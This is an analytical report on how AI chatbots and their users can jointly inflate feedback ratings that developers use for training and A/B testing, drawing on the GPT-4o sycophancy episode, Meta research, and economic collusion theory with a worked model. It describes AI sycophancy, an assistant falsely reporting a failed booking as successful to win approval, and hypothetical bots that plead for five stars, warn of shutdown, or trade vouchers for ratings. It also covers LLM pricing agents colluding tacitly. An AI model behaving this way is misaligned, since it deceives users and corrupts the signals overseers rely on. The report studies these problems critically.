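# Reporter–system collusion: when an AI system and its users both gain from inflated ratings

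## How user ratings steer AI systems, and two ways they become inflated

A user rating is a person's judgement of the output an AI system gave them. On a chatbot, it is usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sometimes a heart, a number of stars or a vote between two replies. Developers collect these ratings to learn how well a system works. Some also train their systems on them, so a rating that is too high can change what the next version does.

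Ratings can be too high because the user chooses to rate generously, or because the system tries to influence the user instead of doing the task well. Reporter–system collusion is, roughly, the case in which each of these depends on the other, with the user willing to be generous and the system's behavior encouraging that willingness. The reporter is the person whose rating someone uses, nearly always the system's user. The relying party is whoever acts on the rating, such as the developer, a later user or a regulator. An inflated rating may benefit the reporter and the system, but it misleads the relying party.

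### From the button to the next model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a three-day itinerary, likes the answer and presses thumbs-up. The rating itself carries very little information, but the developer may also keep the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stores the entire conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it, according to its consumer help page *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but it may do so once they send feedback through the thumbs button, according to a separate page with the same title for commercial products.

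Developers can most simply use thumbs-up ratings by counting them. They use the counts as a proxy for user satisfaction, which nobody can observe directly, and some evidence supports this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether new users of Meta's AI chatbot were still active in the second week. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, with controls for how heavily people used the chatbot on that first day, and it concerns whether people come back rather than whether the answers were good.

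Developers also compare counts in A/B tests, in which they randomly assign some users to a new version of a model and others to the old one, then see which group responds better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs such tests on a small number of ChatGPT users before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI published this explanation after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the update, began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout, and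 later called the launch the wrong decision.

A small number of ratings can decide such comparisons. At Meta, only about one chatbot message in a thousand receives a heart. In one of the A/B tests that Han and colleagues ran, with a million prompts in each group, the new version received 9.7% more hearts than the old. That is about 97 extra hearts, which was enough for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, so it would count hearts from a few dozen generous users as if they came from many different people. Random assignment spreads such users evenly between the versions, but it offers no protection if one version is better at getting hearts from them.

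A thumbs-up has its most lasting effect when the developer trains on it. OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning procedure as giving the model a prompt, having it write responses, rating them, and adjusting the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A training run produces far too many responses for people to rate each one, so a second model, called the reward model, usually supplies the scores. It takes a conversation and a candidate answer and returns a number predicting how well raters would score the answer.

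A preference model is a reward model that learns from comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the scores until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. In the usual form, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

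P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

A thumbs-up does not come with a rejected alternative, so the reward model instead learns to predict how likely an answer is to receive a thumbs-up. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts, about a hundred times the rate in ordinary use. Each example consisted of the conversation, the answer and a label, 1 for a heart and 0 for none. The examples did not record why users gave hearts, so a heart for a correct answer and a heart for a friendly goodbye were both labelled 1. The finished reward model appeared to be poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

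Training a reward model on ratings also spreads the effect of one user's generosity. An undeserved thumbs-up, which would be one wrong entry among many in a product statistic, becomes evidence of what a good answer looks like and affects how the model scores answers that no person will ever rate.

### What developers have confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed all of these uses. Besides the A/B tests, it acknowledged that the April 2025 update "introduced an additional reward signal" from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It is less clear how new the practice was. OpenAI's earlier statement, which a user copied to the company's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described teaching its models with thumbs data as if it were routine. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing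 ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback" but gave no details.

Meta's researchers have published more than anyone else here, and they have not settled on one method. Han and colleagues used predicted hearts directly as a reward in reinforcement learning and tested the results on live users. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger mainly with rewards from a preference model that learned from trained annotators. They used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples. They had the system write several candidate answers, ranked them using the predictions, and added the best to the data for the next version to imitate. They decided against using thumbs-ups as a direct reward because users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when they are saying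 thank you or good night, so a model rewarded directly for thumbs-ups would pick up the pleasantries.

Anthropic and Google have reserved the right to train on ratings without describing how, or how much, they do it. Anthropic's consumer page lists training among the possible uses of feedback, along with analysing its services, conducting research and studying user behaviour. In *Feedback*, the policy for its AI Studio tool, Google says that thumbs ratings and preference votes help it develop its products and "machine learning technologies", which is broad enough to include training. Ratings are attractive as training data because they are free and many companies already have plenty of them, as Carroll pointed out in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the risks of training on ratings.

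This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. Ratings may track quality fairly well while nobody is trying to raise them, but a system trained to raise them will also find ways to do so that have nothing to do with quality. Nie and colleagues ran into this with the twelfth version of their chatbot. On user conversations, their reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but the depth of engagement among actual users fell by 2.9%. That reward model was trained on annotators' judgments, so the problem is not limited to thumbs buttons.

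### Misreporting and manipulation

Goodhart's law predicts that ratings and quality will come apart, but it leaves open who pulls them apart. There are two obvious candidates.

A user misreports when she gives a rating that differs from her own assessment. For example, a user who wants a chatbot to refuse fewer requests might get a sloppy answer to a question it would normally decline. She thinks the answer is worth two stars but gives it five, because she wants more answers of that kind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list such strategic raters among the reasons user feedback is imperfect. Han and colleagues also encountered adversarial feedback. They left it in their training data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

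Manipulation means raising a rating by influencing the reporter instead of improving the work. The clearest example also comes from Williams and colleagues, who trained a model on feedback from simulated users. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The assistant says the booking went through, and the user believes it and gives a thumbs-up. On a five-star scale, the work deserves one star, but the user would sincerely give it five. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but because the users were simulated, it does not show how often this happens in real products.

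Manipulation doesn't have to involve a false statement. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reported that Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of the cases where the forum's readers had decided the poster was wrong. People in the study trusted and preferred an AI that affirmed them, even though it made them less inclined to apologise. If people also press thumbs-up for what they prefer, a system can get good ratings by agreeing with them. OpenAI said of its own data that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

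The two faults call for different remedies because they differ in who is strategic. Economists call a party strategic if its behaviour responds to what it stands to gain. To deal with misreporting, a developer treats the reporter as the strategic party. The developer takes the AI's answer as fixed, assumes the reporter knows what she thinks of it, and tries to make honest reporting her best option. For instance, the developer might pay a bonus for ratings that agree with a later independent check, or give less weight to people who praise everything.

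In manipulation, by contrast, the reporter is honest but has some known weaknesses, and the developer has to keep the system from exploiting them. The system can be strategic without intending anything, because training strengthens whatever behavior has earned reward, whether or not anyone had that behavior in mind. One remedy is Meta's decision to keep predicted thumbs-ups out of reinforcement learning for its character chatbots. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes another, a plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This helps because a traveller who receives a false booking confirmation is pleased only until he gets to the airport.

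Each remedy fixes only one of the two faults. A bonus for honesty would not change the traveller's five-star rating, because he is already reporting honestly. The user who wants fewer refusals would still give sloppy answers five stars even if the system never lied to her or flattered her, because she has her own reasons for doing so. A developer who knows which fault is present can choose the right remedy, and in both of these examples it is easy to tell.

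### The bot that hopes for five stars

A harder case involves a companion bot, a chatbot for conversation and company that users often talk to every day. One user has talked to hers daily for months and has grown fond of it. One evening she asks it for help with a difficult letter to her landlord. The draft is flat, and if a friend asked, she would say it was worth three stars. But just before the rating box appears, the bot writes that it hopes for five stars, and she gives it five.

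She has misreported by two stars, because she knows what she thinks of the letter. The bot has also manipulated her, because its remark raised the rating without improving the letter. But she differs from the user who wants fewer refusals, because that user had a purpose of her own before the system wrote anything. She also differs from the traveller, because she holds no false belief that a correction could remove.

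Suppose she would have given three stars if the bot had not made the remark, and also if the same remark had come from a parking app she cared nothing about. Her rating is two stars too high, and both extra stars would disappear without either the bot's remark or her fondness for the bot. If we attribute to each of them the stars that depend on their contribution, we attribute two to the bot and two to her, for a total of four. This method therefore doesn't settle which of them caused the two-star inflation.

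## What counts as collusion between a user and a system

Neither the companion bot nor its user inflated the rating alone, so it is more useful to ask whether they did it together. This report calls joint inflation collusion when the user and the system both gain from a higher rating, the conduct of each contributes to it, and the rating misleads someone who relies on it.

### Gain, contribution and a misled relying party

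A high rating can earn a user money, a perk, or the continued company of a bot she likes. It is less obvious what a chatbot gains, since it may not want anything. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how to define manipulation by AI, defines incentive without relying on wants. Under its definition, a system has an incentive to behave in some way if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Selection through A/B tests works similarly, since developers keep the versions that users rate highly. On this reading, a bot gains nothing from ratings that its developer never uses for training or for choosing between versions.

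In collusion, the user is willing to rate the system above her own assessment of it, and the system does something that encourages this willingness. The willingness is called leniency when she inflates the rating for the system's sake. To check that both contributions matter, one can remove each in turn and see whether the rating falls.

This pattern appears in German petrol prices. Assad and colleagues found that in local markets with only two competitors, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) puts the rise at 28% and reports no change where a seller had no local competitor.

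An attempt to collude does not by itself count as a contribution. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested groups of AI agents that shared a task and found that agents often planned in text to collude but then chose actions that were not collusive. Similarly, if a bot says it hopes for five stars and the user still gives the three she had in mind, the two have not colluded.

A rating misleads when the relying party wrongly takes it for the user's judgement of the work. Suppose a user gives a letter five stars but comments that it deserved three and that she gave five because she loves the bot. Anyone who reads the comment will understand the rating, but a program that only counts stars will still treat it as her judgement of the letter. (A later section considers whether an attached user's high rating is inflated at all.) The formal definition in Nakamura and colleagues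 has a comparable condition. A coalition colludes if it worsens the outcome, on the designer's own measure, by at least some chosen amount. With ratings, the designer wants an accurate report of the work, and the minimum amount keeps a polite extra half-star from counting as collusion.

### With a deal and without one

Economists call collusion explicit when it rests on an agreement. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes a British case from 2016 in which two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other. They set their repricing software to undercut only their other rivals, and when it malfunctioned, their employees complained to each other by email.

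Collusion is tacit when there is no such agreement. Each firm chooses its most profitable strategy, but the firms all recognise that their profits depend on one another, so prices stay high.

Learning algorithms are a useful precedent because they can collude tacitly without anybody planning it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in simulated markets. The programs used Q-learning, a method that continually updates its estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation, usually picks the best one and occasionally tries another. They were not instructed to collude, could not communicate and had no prior information about the market. They still learned to keep prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one program cut its price,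 prices stayed lower for a while as punishment and then gradually recovered.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives figures from an earlier and simpler version of this experiment, with two programs and only two possible prices. Both programs started at the low price. Across a thousand simulations, they ended up with some form of collusive strategy more than half the time and competed 18.3% of the time. Learning to collude took 165,000 rounds on average, or about 115 days if prices change every minute.

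Language models can skip that long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms and told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and the newer GPT-5.2 gave similar results. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, although neither version hinted at collusion.

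Something similar can happen between a chatbot and its users without any agreement between them. Training on thumbs-up ratings shapes how the chatbot talks, and a user who has grown fond of it gets into the habit of giving them. Unlike the pricing programs, the chatbot and the user adapt at different rates. The user adapts to the version she is talking to, but her ratings shape a later version, which everyone else will use as well.

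The comparison is also imperfect because a user who gives a bot an honest three stars usually has no reason to expect retaliation. Harrington defines collusion by a scheme of rewards and punishments, in which firms that keep prices high can expect their rivals to do the same, and firms that undercut can expect retaliation. Reporter–system collusion is therefore a looser notion than the economists' and needs its own model, which the next section provides.

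The economists' warning against judging by outcomes does apply to ratings. Calvano and colleagues point out that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because algorithms can also set high prices when they fail to learn a better strategy. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes a model in which two firms cannot coordinate, openly or tacitly, yet both repeatedly return to collusive prices for a while before competition resumes. Similarly, an average rating of 4.8 stars does not show that a bot and its users are colluding, because the bot may simply be good.

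### Six cases

The conditions are easier to judge by applying them. The table gives a verdict on six cases, and the reasons follow.

| Case | Misreporting? | Manipulation? | Collusion with the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters a user, who believes it | No | Yes | No |
| A rival company pays a user to rate low | Yes | No | No |
| An attached user rates a bot that never asks | Yes, if she rates above her own assessment | Depends on the source of her generosity | Sometimes, and then tacit |
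| A bot says a low rating may get it shut down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot offers a discount for five stars | Yes | Yes | Yes, explicit |
| Users campaign for a model with text it wrote | Not if they mean what they post | Not if the model only helps | Not if the text is honest |

Suppose a chatbot flatters a student by calling her short story brilliant, and she believes it and presses thumbs-up. She is reporting exactly what she thinks of the reply, so the rating is inflated even if she isn't trying to be generous. The case would be different if she half saw through the praise and rewarded it anyway.

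The user paid by the rival gives ratings that are too low. The system loses from this and did nothing to encourage it, so she is colluding with the rival. This is closer to what researchers on online reviews usually mean by "collusion". *Detecting, Representing and Querying Collusion in Online Rating Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2012) uses the word for groups of users who rate a product unfairly together, usually because the product's owner or a competitor has planned it. The paper's detection method looks for at least two reviewers who have rated at least three of the same products, then checks how similar their scores are, so it would never detect a single user who is generous to a single bot.

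The attached user is harder to classify. Suppose she again gives five stars to a three-star letter, but this time her bot has never mentioned ratings. If she would be just as generous to a plainer bot with the same abilities, she alone is responsible for the misreporting. But she may be responding to the bot's warm manner, and training may have strengthened that manner because it drew good ratings. If so, the bot's conduct contributes to her leniency, and it is tacit collusion if the developer treats the five stars as accurate. The warmth counts as manipulation here because it raises the letter's rating without improving the letter. It would not if she were rating an evening's conversation, where warmth is part of what she is rating.

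The case is clearer when the bot tells her that a low rating may get it shut down. The warning does not improve the letter, and she rates the letter higher than she thinks it deserves so that she can keep the bot. The warning is manipulative even if it is true. If it is false, she has also been misled, like the traveller with the false booking confirmation, though about what her rating will do rather than about the quality of the work.

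It is less clear whether the user and the bot have an agreement. Harrington explains that antitrust courts do not require a clear offer and acceptance, and that it can be enough for one firm to express an intention that others then rely on. By that standard, a plea from the bot followed by five stars from the user comes close to an agreement. But the bot has little to offer in return, because the developer decides whether to keep the bot.

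Giving a user a discount in exchange for a high rating is manipulation because it raises the rating without improving the work. This is true even though some readers may feel that nobody has manipulated the user, since she knowingly agreed to the exchange.

It also matters who came up with the offer. If the company did and the chatbot only passed it on, the user is colluding with the company, and the chatbot is a tool like the poster sellers' software. The ratings won't mislead the company that bought them, though they may well mislead later customers. If instead the chatbot can issue vouchers, and training on ratings has taught it to trade them for high ratings, the user is colluding with the system, and the ratings may mislead the developer.

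The campaign shows why the third condition is necessary. Suppose a developer plans to retire a model, and users who want to keep it ask the model to draft a petition. Both sides contribute to the petition and gain if it succeeds. But people often get help with their writing, and a petition that states what its signers think misleads nobody about their views. It would become misreporting if the text described experiences the users never had, or if a few people posted it under many names, and manipulation if the model had instigated the campaign by exploiting its users' fears.

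### Can a system without intentions collude?

None of these verdicts required the bot to intend anything, and one could object that collusion requires intent. Harrington argues for something close to this as a matter of law, though he accepts that pricing programs collude in the economist's sense. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, covers only agreements, which courts have described as a "meeting of minds". In his example, two managers independently adopt pricing software without foreseeing that it will collude, so there is no meeting of minds between them.

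He also argues that the programs have no minds that could meet. He relies on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are correct, but he doesn't understand a word, and Searle thinks computers are in the same position. If a program understands nothing, it cannot share an understanding with anyone. By this argument, a user and the system they rate cannot have a meeting of minds, because only the user has a mind.

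One reply is to define intent by how a system works. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The paper states that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses a more detailed test, under which a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it.

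A bot that warns of its own shutdown might pass such a test, but a bot that ends every chat with a tender good night because training happened to reward the phrase would fail, since it probably makes no prediction about ratings. Yet the good night could inflate ratings as much as the warning. This is a reason to leave intent out of the definition, even in the thinner sense, because requiring it would exclude many of the tacit cases.

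In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that antitrust law does not depend on intent. Firms can legally admit that they hope rivals will match a price rise, as long as they have no agreement. Good intentions do not excuse an agreement that harms competition. In Sethi's view, the law can already cover pricing algorithms that collude on their own.

This dispute matters mainly because it affects who is to blame. If a bot cannot intend anything, we have to consider the responsibility of the people around it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests we can attribute the designer's or user's intentions to the system, or ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does. Sethi points out that companies already answer for their employees and thinks they should answer for their AI systems too. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice made a similar point in a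 speech that Fish and colleagues quote: "'The model did it' is not compliance." The user also deserves some blame for misreporting, but it would be odd to blame a lonely person as heavily as a company whose training led a bot to plead with her.

American courts have not settled the matter. Sethi describes a 2025 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that competitors do not form an agreement merely by subscribing to the same pricing service. 何 (2026), in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, reported for a Taiwanese news service that in July 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, found it plausible that Atlantic City casino hotels had colluded through shared pricing software, which is not yet a finding that they did. The case also concerns managers who chose the software and allegedly followed its advice 90% of the time, so it offers little guidance on collusion without human involvement.

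The choice of remedy depends much less on intent. Harrington thinks that self-taught collusion between pricing programs is currently legal, and Sethi thinks it is not, but they recommend similar tests. Harrington would ban pricing algorithms with certain properties and detect them by reading the code or feeding in data and observing the resulting prices. Sethi would have experts inspect the code or run the algorithm in a simulated market. Neither test requires knowing what anyone intended. The regulators' proposals in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) also target conduct, by banning either the algorithms or the channels through which they communicate. Likewise, a developer who finds that a bot's plea for five stars raises ratings can remove the plea without first deciding whether the bot intended that effect.

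Intent can affect whether the remedy will last. Sethi quotes Justice Brandeis, who thought courts should consider intent because it can help them "interpret facts and predict consequences". If a bot merely repeats a phrase that training rewarded, removing the phrase solves the problem, at least until the next round of training. If the bot plans how to get higher ratings, it may find another way to get them, and the developer will also have to change what training rewards.

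## How a shared interest raises a rating: a worked model

The companion bot's user rated it two stars too high. Crediting each side with every star that depended on it gave a total of four. A small model illustrates where the extra two come from, using invented numbers that nobody has estimated from real users.

### The user's choice

Let q be the number of stars the work merits. The system either tries to influence the user (a = 1) or doesn't (a = 0). Influence may improve her honest opinion of the work by an amount η, the Greek letter eta, so her own assessment is

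v = q + ηa

She then picks the rating r that makes the following expression as large as possible:

−(c/2)(r − v)² + w·g·r

The first part is her discomfort at giving a rating she doesn't believe, and c is how much shading bothers her. Because the gap between r and v is squared, a small kindness causes her almost no discomfort, but the discomfort grows quickly as the gap widens. The second part is her satisfaction from helping the system. It depends on her leniency w and her stake g, which is how much she believes the rating affects what happens to the system.

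The model multiplies leniency by stake because neither raises a rating on its own. A user has no reason to inflate her rating if she loves her bot but thinks nobody looks at ratings, or if she thinks her rating will decide the future of a parking app she doesn't care about.

Leniency itself has two sources:

w = w₀ + βa

Here w₀ is the leniency she would have anyway, and β is how much the system's influence adds to it.

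To find her best rating, consider what happens as she nudges it upwards. Each small step gains her wg and costs her c(r − v), which grows as she moves further from her own view. She stops when the two are equal, which gives

r = v + wg/c

Written out in full, her rating is

r = q + ηa + w₀g/c + βag/c

Suppose the work merits three stars, so q = 3, and let η = 0.3, w₀ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, with g, c and a all equal to 1. Her own assessment is 3.3 and her leniency is 0.7, so she gives 4.0. Of the one star of inflation, 0.3 is manipulation that she sincerely believes and 0.2 is her own leniency. The remaining 0.5 comes from the last term, which contains both the system's influence and her stake. This joint part is both misreporting and manipulation.

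| Situation | a | g | c | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence and stake both present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Shading costs twice as much | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.65 |
| No stake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.3 |
| No influence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Neither influence nor stake | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |

Removing the stake lowers the rating by 0.7, and removing the influence lowers it by 0.8. Together that makes 1.5 stars, although the rating was only one star too high. The surplus of 0.5 is the joint part, which disappears in both cases and so gets counted twice. One can recover it from the four ratings with c = 1:

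4.0 − 3.3 − 3.2 + 3.0 = 0.5

An experiment that switches influence and stake on and off separately can estimate the joint part in the same way. The letter to the landlord is the extreme case. With η = 0, w₀ = 0 and β = 2, all the inflation is joint, so counting the joint part twice gives four stars of inflation instead of two.

Doubling the cost of shading halves the user's own leniency and the joint part but does not change the 0.3 that she believes. Her rating will not fall below 3.3, however costly shading becomes.

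Inflated ratings mislead a developer when the inflation differs between the things being compared. If everyone inflated by exactly one star, the developer could correct the ratings by subtracting a star. But suppose one version of a bot influences its users and writes letters that merit 3.0, while another leaves its users alone and writes letters that merit 3.5. With the same numbers as before, the first version is rated 4.0 and the second 3.7, so the version that writes worse letters gets the higher rating.

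### Where the simple version misleads

The formula adds leniency when the bot's influence is on and removes it when the influence is off, but fondness probably doesn't fade that quickly. If a developer silences the bot's appeals for one evening, the user may still have the leniency she built up over the previous months. In that case her w stays at 0.7 and she gives 3.7, where the formula predicts 3.2. The comparison of four ratings becomes 4.0 − 3.3 − 3.7 + 3.0, which is zero. The developer would conclude that there was no joint part and that the user was simply generous, even though the bot's earlier conduct added half a star.

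A longer test would work better. If half of the acquired leniency faded each month, the rating would drop from 3.7 to 3.45 after one month without influence and to about 3.3 after two. But the rate of fading is unlikely to be the same for every user.

The rating scale also distorts the result. The formula allows any number, but most rating boxes allow only whole stars. A user who wants to give 3.3 or 3.2 will give three, and only the user who wants to give 4.0 will give four. The whole star then seems to be joint, because neither influence nor stake moves the rating without the other. A ceiling at five stars has the opposite effect. If the work merits 4.5, the formula gives 4.8 with influence alone, 4.7 with the stake alone and 5.5 with both, but the user can't give more than 5.0. The joint part is then calculated as 5.0 − 4.8 − 4.7 + 4.5 = 0. Averaging over many users helps with rounding,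 because their preferred ratings fall at different points between the stars, but it doesn't help with the ceiling. The ceiling matters for companion bots if their users already give mostly fives.

The joint part exists in this model because of the assumption that influence increases leniency. If β were zero, the bot could still manipulate the user's opinion and she could still be generous, but the two effects would just add up. So the model can't show that real users and systems collude, only what one would have to observe to say that they do.

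### The engineer and the faulty pieces

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) models a principal who wants some work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who observes the agent and reports to the principal. Tirole published the model in 1986, and *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for his Nobel prize, credits it as the first formal game-theoretic analysis of collusion in hierarchical organisations.

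In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The factory owner can see that the pieces have arrived but not how good they are. He therefore employs a production engineer to test a sample and report how many are faulty, but the engineer can lie about the number.

If the engineer and the worker cannot make deals, the owner can pay the engineer the same wage whatever she reports, which leaves her no reason to lie, and reduce the worker's pay when she finds more faults. He then does as well as if he had tested the pieces himself.

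This solution fails once the worker can do the engineer favours that the owner can't observe. The worker gains from a low count and the engineer loses nothing by reporting one, so even a small favour is enough to persuade her. If the owner makes the engineer's pay depend on her report, she and the worker will choose whichever report brings them the most in total and share the proceeds. In this example, the owner can't get the information however much he pays, and he would be better off without the engineer.

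That result is so extreme because the owner sees only the delivery. Tirole notes that if the owner can also observe something related to the true quality, he can tie the supervisor's reward to it and give her a reason to be strict. In a factory, this might be the number of pieces customers return. Hidden deals do no harm if the results show up in money and the supervisor doesn't mind risk. The owner can then take a fixed sum and let her keep the rest, so that she bears the loss from covering for bad work.

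For ratings, the developer is the principal, the system is the agent and the user is the supervisor. The developer can't read every answer, but each user knows what she thought of the answer she got. An ordinary thumbs button is like the engineer's fixed wage, because the user's reward is the same (nothing) whichever way she votes. This works well enough as long as the system has nothing to offer her.

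The favours in Tirole's paper fit this setting well because he expected most of them not to involve money. Such favours are harder to prove than a bribe, which can serve as evidence of a deal. Workers can spare their foreman complaints and strikes, and defence contractors can offer jobs to the officials who dealt with them. Tirole also lists mutual affection and respect. He drew on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and were hard to get information from.

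No court enforces such arrangements. Tirole thought they usually depend on the supervisor and the agent continuing to deal with each other, so a longer relationship makes collusion easier. He thought social custom, a sense of honour and the fear of hurting someone face to face could play a role in short relationships. Users may feel a similar fear when they give a friendly chatbot a low rating.

### The price of disclosure

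Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole then calculated what it takes to keep a supervisor honest, applying the model to regulation in 1991, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. In their version, a government authority relies on an agency to oversee a firm whose costs are either high or low. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's cost level, and it can hide this proof but can't forge it.

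A firm with high costs is happy for the proof to come out, since it shows that the firm's job is difficult. A firm with low costs would rather hide the proof, because while the authority remains unsure, it can collect payments intended for a firm with high costs and keep the difference, which economists call an information rent. The low-cost firm is willing to spend up to the whole of that rent on favours for the agency.

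The authority can respond by rewarding the agency when it discloses low costs. Suppose hiding the evidence is worth B to the agent, and a share k of any side payment reaches the supervisor. The rest is lost because favours are an inefficient way to pay people. A job offer, for example, may cost the firm more than it is worth to the official. If s is the reward for disclosure, then collusion does not pay as long as

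s ≥ kB

This is the collusion-proofness condition. If hiding the evidence is worth 10 to the agent and 60% of a side payment reaches the supervisor, honest disclosure must pay at least 6. A reward of 5 would be too low. The agent could spend 9 on favours, of which 5.4 would reach the supervisor, and both would be better off than if she disclosed. With a reward of 6, the agent would have to spend all 10 just to match it. (A supervisor who takes the bribe when the two are equal needs slightly more than 6.)

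The authority can also meet the condition by lowering B. If it reimburses more of the firm's actual costs, the firm gains less by passing for a high-cost one, but it also has less reason to save money. The Academy's paper points out that such weak incentives can look like bad regulation even when they are a sensible response to the threat of capture. Rewarding the agency has a drawback too, because the authority has to pay for it with taxes that distort the economy.

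Economists usually consider only contracts that meet this condition because of the collusion-proofness principle, which holds that a principal can do as well with a contract that leaves no room for side deals as with one that allows them. Roughly, if the principal can predict the side deal, he can write its outcome into the contract. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, showed that the principle still holds when extortion can shift gains from one colluder to the other. They also found that hiring a supervisor with less bargaining power than the agent does not help the principal.

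The 60% is a convenient simplification from the earlier literature, which assumed that some fraction of each side payment was lost. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, considered this a weakness and derived the loss from what the colluders don't know about each other. In their model, the supervisor has some information about the agent's costs but doesn't know them exactly. She makes him a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. To keep more of the gains for herself, she has to distort the deal, so the pair sometimes fail to tell the lie that would have served them best, which benefits the principal.

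The supervisor is therefore most valuable to the principal when her information about the agent's costs is only partly accurate. Her reports are useless if her clue tells her nothing, but also if she knows the costs exactly, because she and the agent then act as one. In a related paper, *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort found that the loss on side deals depends on how much the colluders stand to gain, how accurate the supervision is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. So if the value of hiding the evidence rose from 10 to 20, the required reward would not necessarily rise from 6 to 12, because the 60% might change as well.

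### The price of an honest rating

The rating model has a version of the same condition. Suppose a developer could pay the user a bonus whenever her rating matched her own assessment exactly. To be effective, the bonus would have to be worth at least as much to her as what she gains by shading. In the model's units of satisfaction, that gain is

(wg)²/(2c)

With the original numbers, this gain is 0.245. Without the system's influence, her leniency is 0.2 and the gain is 0.02. The influence multiplies her leniency by three and a half, but she gives up about twelve times as much by rating honestly, because the gain depends on the square of her leniency.

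The user may also have a fixed dislike of lying, however small the lie. If that dislike is worth 0.1 to her, shading isn't worthwhile without the system's influence, and she gives an honest 3.0. The influence raises the value of shading to 0.245, which outweighs her dislike, so she gives 4.0. The system therefore affects whether she misreports at all, and because her own leniency shows only when the system encourages it, the joint part grows from 0.5 to 0.7.

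The bonus would bring the rating down only to 3.3, the user's honest opinion, and leave the manipulation in place. The developer also can't tell when to pay it, because only the user knows her own assessment. In the regulation model, the authority can verify the evidence once the agency produces it, but a star rating is soft information, meaning the user can report anything and nobody can check it directly.

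### Where the comparison with a bribed supervisor breaks down

Laffont and Tirole advise reducing what the parties gain from hiding evidence. This clearly applies here, because a smaller stake g means less shading. Other parts of the analogy are weaker, mainly because the user's side benefit is affection.

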